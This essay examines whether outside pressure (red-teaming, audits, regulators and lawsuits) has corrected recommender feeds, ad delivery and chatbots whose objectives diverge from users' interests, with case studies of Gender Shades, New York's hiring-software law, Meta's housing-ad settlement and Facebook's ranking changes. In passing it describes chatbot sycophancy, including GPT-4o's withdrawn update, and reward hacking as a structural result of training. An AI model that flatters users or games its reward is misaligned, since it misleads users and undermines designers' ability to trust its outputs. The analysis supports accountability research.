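# Whether red-teaming, audits and regulation have corrected deployed systems that work against their users

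## What it would mean for outside pressure to correct a system

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user of an online service, and in what order. A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Companies build both in much the same way. They pick a quantity they can measure, called the system's objective, and train or tune the system to maximise it. TikTok's feed appears to run on a combination of likes, comments and play time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users in training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering them.

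A system can get better at meeting its objective without serving its users better. A person may watch a video to the end and regret it, or give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agreed with a bad plan. Divergence from users is the gap between what a system maximises and what its users want on reflection, or what serves their interests. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found this gap in Twitter's feed, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking algorithm picked for them. The best-known form in chatbots is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests.

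On an optimistic view, people outside the company can find where a system diverges from its users' interests and get it fixed, through testing before release, audits, regulators and courts. If so, pressure should change the system's objective and leave users better off. A rival view holds that divergence is inherent in optimising any measurable stand-in for what people want. In that case, pressure may change the objective, but new harms will follow each repair. Another rival view holds that firms answer pressure with symbolic compliance. If that is right, they will add policies, offices and settings that look like a response without changing the product's objective.

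### The ranking formula

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe the sequence that most large platforms follow. Automated filters remove forbidden items. A rough model cuts the remainder, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates. A ranking model then gives each candidate a score, and a last pass rearranges the top of the list for variety, so that one author does not fill the screen. The objective sits in the score, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

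score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action on the item, such as liking, sharing or commenting, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. If viewing time is included, its term is an expected number of seconds instead of a probability. X (2026), formerly Twitter, lists fifteen predicted actions in the documentation for its For You feed and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. Ordering content this way is called engagement-based ranking. It relies more on implicit signals, which platforms infer from behaviour such as viewing time, than on explicit signals, in which users say what they want by answering a survey or tapping "not interested".

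Suppose a feed has to order two videos. For video A, the model predicts 40 seconds of viewing and a 0.3 chance that the user would call the video worthwhile. For video B, it predicts 25 seconds and a 0.8 chance. A feed that counts only seconds puts A first. If the company adds 40 times the chance of a "worthwhile" verdict to the score, A gets 40 + 40 × 0.3 = 52 and B gets 25 + 40 × 0.8 = 57, so B ranks first.

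| Weight on the user's verdict | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | A |
| 20 | 46 | 41 | A |
| 40 | 52 | 57 | B |

Adding the verdict is an objective-level change, meaning that it alters what the system maximises by changing its signals, their weights or its reward. The order of this pair flips only if the verdict's weight is above 30, so a company could set the weight at 20, truthfully announce that its feed now takes account of users' verdicts, and leave the order unchanged. Outsiders would struggle to notice. For example, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X has released and found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of zero. X did not release the values it actually uses.

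Many remedies leave the ranking score unchanged. A daily cap of an hour stops viewing after an hour, but until then A still comes before B. An opt-out feed, such as one in order of posting, helps the people who switch to it, but everyone who stays in the ranked feed still sees A first. A clearer "not interested" button makes A easier to dismiss after it appears. The cap is a constraint on a system whose objective stays the same. The button and the option to switch feeds are interface changes, which alter what users can press or see but not the objective.

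The categories overlap a little. Thorburn and colleagues point out that a bigger like button attracts more taps, which makes each tap a weaker sign of value, and a platform that feeds dismissals back into its scores can get better data from a clearer dismiss button. Objective-level changes also don't always do more good. An effective cap may help a teenager who is losing sleep more than any reweighting would.

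Companies know how to use explicit signals in ranking. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a Twitter trial with millions of users that treated a tap on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a tweet. A model learned from those taps how strongly a retweet, a reply or a click indicates value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. The participants saw much unrealised potential in such signals but also serious technical barriers, including the quantity and quality of the data.

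### Goodhart's law and the incomplete proxy

The argument that divergence is inherent starts from Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control what happens. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012. Clickbait thumbnails spread, and the company switched to ranking by expected watch time.

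*Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. First, when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, choosing the highest-scoring options selects partly for error. Second, hard optimisation can push a system into unusual conditions where the correlation no longer holds. Third, the proxy and the goal may only share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of chatbot answers, where length may go with quality because informative answers run long, so training on the score produces longer answers that are no better. Fourth, someone may game the measure on purpose.

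How much damage comes from optimizing a measure instead of the true goal depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring items a higher score goes with lower true value. Goodhart's law alone therefore does not show that a feed tuned for watch time must hurt the people who watch it.

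*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result under stated assumptions. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a machine pursues an objective that covers only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps increasing its objective as far as it can and gives no weight to the omitted attributes except where they affect that objective.

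Their illustration is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. For example, the feed could start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, with an objective that counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system trades the last two attributes for the first two, it reaches 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20, and everyone has gained. But the system continues the trade. At 7, 7, 1 and 1 the total is back to 16, and when diversity and well-being reach zero it is about 14, which is lower than at the start.

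The general theorem has two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns will typically ensure. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective covers and whichever algorithm is used. This result depends heavily on the objective staying fixed and the optimisation continuing long enough, but real companies retune their systems and real users can leave.

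Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then drop the assumption that the objective stays fixed and let the person replace it, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This formalizes the hope placed in accountability. The machine must be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to gain on included ones. At each interval, the person picks the attributes where a little more resource would add the most utility. Near the current state, every gain on that objective is then a real gain, so a series of short steps is guaranteed to bring improvement. In the feed above, a supervisor would start with revenue and engagement quality, the two lowest attributes, and halt the system when each reached five. The guarantee holds only if the system moves slowly relative to the corrections.

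The paper also proves that if constraints stop the machine from disturbing any attribute its objective omits, gains on that objective are gains in utility. A time cap constrains one such attribute, but the theorem requires constraints on all of them.

These conditions are hard for outsiders to meet on a real platform. They would need to observe how users are faring, including in ways nobody logs, judge which neglected attribute matters most now, and alter the objective before the system has changed. Platforms adjust their weights regularly, while a lawsuit can take years. Motive is also a problem. In the model, the person who sets the objective also suffers when it is wrong, but on a platform the company sets it and the users suffer. Companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another essay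 from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Outsiders therefore have to supply a reason to correct the system as well as the information for doing it.

Wang and Huang (2026) state the pessimistic view most bluntly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the designer intended, is a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. No evaluation covers every dimension of quality, so a system with finite effort shifts it towards the dimensions that the evaluation covers or overweights. If human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward overweights satisfaction relative to accuracy, and training produces sycophancy. They argue that if designers patch this, new gaming tends to appear on an unmonitored dimension. Feeds may behave similarly. The Twitter study found that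 ranking by users' stated preferences would reduce angry and partisan content but might reinforce echo chambers.

The proof establishes less than the slogan suggests, because it compares the trained system with an ideal allocation of effort, and a system can improve greatly while still falling short of that ideal. Wang and Huang themselves recommend wider evaluation on the riskiest dimensions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the exploitation of flawed proxies inevitable but lists continual updating of the reward signal among the remedies. The remaining dispute is whether anyone corrects real systems often enough and at the right point.

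### Symbolic compliance

The other rival is Lauren Edelman's theory about organisations, developed from American employers' responses to civil-rights law. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book *Working Law*, summarises the finding that employers adopt practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. When the law imposes a broad duty whose practical meaning is unclear, employers respond with visible measures, such as a written policy or a grievance procedure, and these spread from firm to firm. Judges may then come to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, although Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes that some courts look past it and hold the employer liable anyway. Where judges do accept it, the regulated firms have in effect written the standard they must meet, which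 Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives to argue that trainings, audits and paper trails are also taking the place of protection in privacy law. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had often established review processes and documentation, but these stayed separate from decisions about the product's direction, largely because ethics staff had no authority over those decisions.

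The same interviews contain evidence for the optimists, because staff could influence product teams by invoking regulation. This did not work for issues that were neither compliance matters nor product defects. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that managerial versions of compliance are not always detrimental. A compliance office is therefore weak evidence either way until someone checks what happened to the product.

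### How the pressure works

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail, usually before release. They pose as malicious or vulnerable users, record what goes wrong and report it to the developer, which can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the launch or carry on. The report puts pressure on managers, because a documented failure is hard to ignore and will embarrass them if it surfaces later. But the testers cannot force the developer to act, and they find only the failures they thought to provoke in the time they had. They can easily miss harm that builds up over months of ordinary use.

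In an audit, someone outside the team that built a system examines it against a stated standard or question. Researchers often do this without the company's help, for example by running fake accounts and recording what a feed serves them. Bekavac and Mayer observe that such methods can show how a system behaves but not why. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal audit modelled on financial accounting, in which an external auditor checks a company against fixed criteria. It also reports that the field lacks agreed standards. Audits put pressure on companies through publicity and sometimes through law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year and undergo an independent audit. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025),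 a platform that receives a negative result must take corrective action.

Regulators can investigate a company, set out the alleged breach, and then impose a fine, order a change or settle on binding terms. What they can order depends on the law they enforce, which may have little to do with the system's objective. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid checkmark, its advertising repository and researchers' access to data, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision did not concern ranking. The Digital Services Act also obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but this does not change the ordinary feed. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks could reach further, since the Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

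Plaintiffs in a lawsuit seek damages or a court order, and before trial their lawyers can obtain internal documents that may reveal which metrics the company pursued and what it knew about the effects. The prospect of damages and disclosure can lead a company to settle. A payment or a new parental control is easier to agree on in a settlement, and to verify afterwards, than a change to a ranking weight.

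### Four questions, and the one behind them

To tell correction from its substitutes, one has to ask four things of any case:

1. What did the outsiders demand?
2. What did the company change?
3. Did the change reach the system's objective, or only its limits and interface?
4. What evidence shows that users were better off?

The demand comes first because a company that was required to add a notice, and did, has fully complied. If the result is disappointing, the people who asked for a notice are responsible. Answering the last question requires outcome evidence, which measures what happened to users after the change. For a time limit, that could mean measuring whether people sleep longer after switching it on, since counting how many switch it on measures only adoption.

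Full answers would still not show what the company would have done without outside pressure. YouTube, for example, had its own reasons to stop ranking by clicks. A feature that appears a month after a complaint may have been in development for a year, so the complaint may not have caused it. Outside pressure can also have an effect before anyone makes a formal demand, as when a company changes its product because it expects a law. Internal documents help if they record when and why the company made a decision. It also helps to know whether the company made the change only where the regulator has power, or reversed it once the pressure ended. Comparison with a rival that faced no demand is weaker evidence, because rivals copy each other and fear the same regulators.

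It is also hard to tell whether a correction caused a change in outcomes. If teenagers spend less time in an app after a cap takes effect, the cap may have worked, the school term may have begun, or they may have moved to a different app. The most reliable test is to apply the change to a random half of users and compare them with the other half. Platforms are well placed to run such experiments but have published very little about the effects of their ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to recommendation algorithms identified only two studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms.

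## Outside audits of facial analysis, hiring software and Facebook's ad delivery

Several audits for discrimination had follow-ups that checked what had changed. An audit of facial analysis software relied on publicity alone to put pressure on companies. New York City law requires audits of hiring software, and audits of Facebook's advertising contributed to a federal lawsuit. In each case, the system could work well for most people and still fail a particular group, so a company that checked only average performance could easily miss the problem.

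### Gender Shades and the re-test

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

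Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) retested the three products on the same portraits in August 2018. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, two vendors the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
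| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The named companies cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points and improved most on darker-skinned women. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates on those women within the range where the named companies had started. An industry-wide improvement should have lowered their error rates too, so the comparison makes it more likely that the publicity mattered.

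The comparison does not prove that being named in the audit led companies to improve their software. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those two had improved over the same period. The companies named in the first audit were not chosen at random, and they may have been better placed to respond. They also knew which kind of portrait they had failed on, so they could have tuned their software to do well on official photographs of politicians without doing equally well on, say, security footage. The re-test measured only benchmark performance, so it does not show whether the improved software spared anyone a wrong decision.

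Fixing the failure the audit found was also in the companies' interest. Customers buy classification software to get correct answers, and a company can close a gap like this with more varied training photographs while still training for accuracy. A feed that earns money from viewing that its users regret is a harder case, because the company profits from the failure.

### New York City's law on hiring software

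New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a hiring practice deserves scrutiny, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued under ordinary discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence.

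*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may exclude some historical data if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits conducted under the law while building compliance software for their company, Eticas.ai. They say other cities should do better on data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups, among other things.

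For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit could therefore mean that an employer is exempt or that it is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results kept them private.

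The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it.

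Most employers in the sample did not produce even the visible procedures that Edelman's theory predicts. The law required disclosure, but employers disclosed only a little, and the published counts contain no evidence that any vendor changed a tool or any candidate fared better.

### How neutral ads reached skewed audiences

An ad on Facebook passes through two stages. In the first, the advertiser supplies the text and image, sets a budget and chooses an audience. In the second, called delivery, Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. It holds an automated auction among eligible ads whenever a user's screen has space for one.

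Early criticism of Facebook's ad system concerned how advertisers could choose their audience. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica placed housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook restricted the targeting options, and in a 2019 settlement it agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, gender and certain kinds of location. But these limits would help little if Facebook's delivery of the ads still sorted people by sex or race.

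In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested Facebook's ad delivery by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They kept the chosen audience the same and varied one feature at a time. Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people they reached but not their race, so the researchers built audiences in which a recipient's location revealed their race.

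Budget alone changed who saw an ad on Facebook. With the same targeting, the same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one. This is consistent with other advertisers bidding more to reach women, so that an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. The ad's content had a much larger effect. A bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was more than 80% male, and a cosmetics ad one that was more than 90% female.

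That could have been Facebook's software responding to who clicked. To check, Ali and colleagues made the images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the picture. Stereotypically male and female images still reached measurably different audiences. Because viewers could not see the pictures, Facebook's own automated estimate of relevance must have caused the difference.

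Ali and colleagues then placed ads for real jobs and homes. With identical targeting, the audience for their lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Some housing ads went to audiences that were over 72% Black, and others to audiences that were closer to half Black. The researchers say they can't generalise from their own ads to all job and housing ads on Facebook.

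The ads were set to maximize clicks, so Facebook's system showed them to the people it predicted were most likely to click. Those predictions could have been right on average, if men do click on ads for lumber jobs more often. But a woman who wanted such a job would still be less likely to see the ad, and she wouldn't know she had missed it.

### From the audit to the settlement

The legal case began with a complaint about both ad targeting and ad delivery, not with the study. An official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed the complaint in August 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Meta, Facebook's parent company. When the housing department brought charges the next year, Facebook replied that it had "no evidence" that delivery played any part in discrimination, but the study by Ali and colleagues provided some.

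The Justice Department then took over the case and sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta had intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups unequally. Meta settled at once, and the court approved the terms on 27 June.

Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly described a protected characteristic. It also gave up the Special Ad Audience tool, which found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. An outside audit had found persistent demographic bias in that tool despite the measures Meta accepted in a 2019 settlement, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

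Meta now had to build a system to bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. It was also fined $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* That sum was too small to influence Meta, so the pressure came from the court's power to supervise the company until June 2026. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that earlier negotiations over algorithmic bias had failed. In his view, fixing the bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

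### The Variance Reduction System, step by step

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for American housing ads in January 2023. Imana and colleagues describe its operation, drawing on the settlement, Meta's technical papers and the monitor's documents:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for unlabelled housing ads and refuses to run them.
2. Meta estimates a baseline. It takes the people eligible to see the ad, adds up all the ads they saw from any advertiser in the past 30 days, and works out what share went to each group. It uses a sample of about 6,000 users.
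3. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta works out what share of the ad's own showings went to each group. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. It adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals.
4. Meta calculates the gap between the two sets of shares, called the variance.
5. A machine-learning module raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers to shrink the gap. The system then measures again and repeats the adjustment while the ad runs.

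The variance is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

variance = ½ × Σ |baseline share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the baseline, but 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the baseline, Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men.

The adjustment works through the auction, where the ad with the highest total value wins:

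total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. An ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.09. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25, the total rises to 0.095 and the ad wins, even though the user's predicted chance of clicking is still only 0.03.

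The module receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to reduce the variance. Advertisers see none of this; they set a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

### What the monitor found

The settlement defined success by coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stayed within 10% or within 5%. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that rose in stages during 2023, and chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check every four months whether Meta had met them. For ads shown more than 1,000 times, the table compares the first period, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), with the fifth, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

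| Variance | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, including the separate targets for ads shown at least 300 times. Few other cases of outside pressure have produced such specific numbers about a system's behaviour.

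Guidehouse had limited independence from Meta, which proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Platforms similarly pay for their own audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and found no differences on any measure, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts.

Guidehouse tested the method further by inventing a set of users and ads and having Meta process them. The noise Meta adds for privacy made its results look worse, lowering the share of invented ads that fell within 5% from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%. The later report identifies circumstances in which noise could make the results look better, but Guidehouse concluded that these circumstances did not affect its verdict. A more basic limitation is that coverage alone doesn't show how the same ads would have fared without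 the system.

### The independent test

To answer that question, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once with the system and once without. Labelling an ad as housing switched the system on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They drew audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex, and spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours. Testing six ads for two characteristics with three audiences produced 36 pairs.

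The system reduced the variance in ad delivery by race from more than 10% in all 18 comparisons to less than 10% in every one, and to less than 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

One part of this result is weaker than it looks, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. Delivery of those ads was bound to be fairly close to their own average. The raw audience figures are more convincing: in all three repetitions, the hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

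Meta's system met its target partly by showing ads less and raising what advertisers paid to show them. Ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, an effect known as levelling down.

A loss of that average size would not cancel the benefit to a group that had been badly underrepresented in an ad's audience. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 people without the system, of whom 300 are Black. If the system cuts the total to 900 but raises the Black share to 42%, the ad reaches 378 Black users. If 400 of the original 1,000 had been Black, the same change would reduce their number to 378. The system therefore helps a group most when the original skew was large, and it can reduce the number of group members who see the ad when delivery was already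 close to balanced.

The settlement's terms permitted this outcome. They measured balance by showings instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also gave every ad above the threshold equal weight, whether a thousand people saw it or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated from 32,867 political ads that a platform leaving out the largest 19% of ads, as the race target allows, would exempt 78.9% of all showings. The estimate assumes that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. They present this as a loophole and do not show that Meta used it.

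The losses were also avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the result with a single campaign under Meta's system. Splitting the budget reached more people in each group in the vast majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates race for the Variance Reduction System and could split budgets for them.

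### Where the law applied and where it did not

Meta extended the system to employment and credit ads in October 2023, although the settlement covered only housing ads and no court had set targets for the other two kinds. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented the extension as another step towards fairness.

Imana and colleagues ran their hair product ad under each label. Its audience was 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as employment or credit, not far below the 60–65% with no label. Variance stayed above the settlement's 10% threshold for housing. The test used one ad and three audiences, so it cannot establish how Meta treats job ads in general. But the company and product were the same throughout, and the strong correction appeared only under the label that a court was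 supervising, which suggests that legal pressure mattered.

### A constraint inside the auction

The Variance Reduction System goes further than most remedies because it changes the score that decides which ad a person sees. Its bid multiplier acts like the penalty engineers often add to keep an optimising system within a limit, so it could be mistaken for a change of objective.

On balance, the system is a constraint on ad delivery. Meta still predicts who will click, learns those predictions from users' behaviour and rewards ads for the actions they are expected to produce. The system counteracts those predictions only to keep the audience's make-up within bounds, and only for ads in the labelled categories. It does not check whether a user is looking for a home. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance optimisation for housing, job and credit ads, which would come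 closer to changing what ad delivery optimises for.

The fall in reach also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about incomplete objectives. The settlement protected the balance of the audience, which ad delivery had neglected, but not reach or cost, and both got worse. The damage was modest, and a supervisor who measured reach could have asked for a fix, but Guidehouse's task was to verify coverage, and it received no information about costs.

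The evidence on outcomes covers only who saw the ads. That is still more evidence than New York's hiring law produced, and it comes from experiments as well as company reports. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues measured whether people in neglected groups found homes they would otherwise have missed.

### After June 2026

The settlement placed Meta under court supervision through 27 June 2026, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also notes. Public reporting had dwindled long before then. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five monitoring reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. Meta had promised to post new reports on the page carrying Austin's announcement, but in July 2026 the newest entry there was from December 2023.

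Some of the surrounding rules stayed in place after the deadline. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded in July 2026 that Meta still required housing, employment and financial advertisers to label their ads. Meta's help page on the labels was still up when ConductAtlas copied it in late August. But the labels also trigger limits on targeting, so their continued use does not show that Meta still adjusts bids, and it is not publicly clear whether it does. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired test, which cost $1,440 for 72 ads at $20 each.

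## Facebook's and YouTube's ranking changes under public pressure

Meta built its housing-ad correction under a court's supervision. Facebook and YouTube have also changed how they rank posts and videos after complaints from staff, publishers, journalists and politicians, with no order from a court or regulator. Internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021 record some of the reasoning. These cases test whether criticism alone can change a system's objective, and whether voluntary changes last.

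### The move to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and predicted that users would spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that, according to internal memos, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

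The company called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff chose the weights in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and ran experiments on whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. In the first half of 2018, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

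Facebook designed this objective-level change using explicit signals from surveys. But the surveys apparently covered who was interacting and how, not the content of the posts or comments, so a five-word insult could earn as many points as a five-word compliment. Many of the people surveyed also placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a bare reshare still counted as much as five likes.

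Problems appeared within months. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were going viral while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. An internal Facebook analysis in November found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties have a motive to blame the platform for their own tone, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

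The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, but Metz describes a 2019 research note that lists time spent viewing the feed among the measures that rose. Facebook also adjusted quickly where MSI reduced the number of users. It found in April 2018 that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing in more video in 11 countries.

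So far this fits the pessimists' prediction. Facebook repaired an objective that overvalued passive viewing, and the replacement overvalued argument.

### How the angry reaction fell to zero

Before the launch, one employee asked whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts. Colleagues replied that it might, according to an account of the documents that Canal Meio published. The table applies the successive weights to two invented posts, ignoring comments and the multipliers for closeness. Post A gets 50 likes, and Post B gets 10 likes and 20 angry reactions.

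| Date | Points for an angry reaction | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 5 | 50 | 110 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 50 | 90 |
| By mid-2020 | 1.5 | 50 | 40 |
| After the September 2020 decision | 0 | 50 | 10 |

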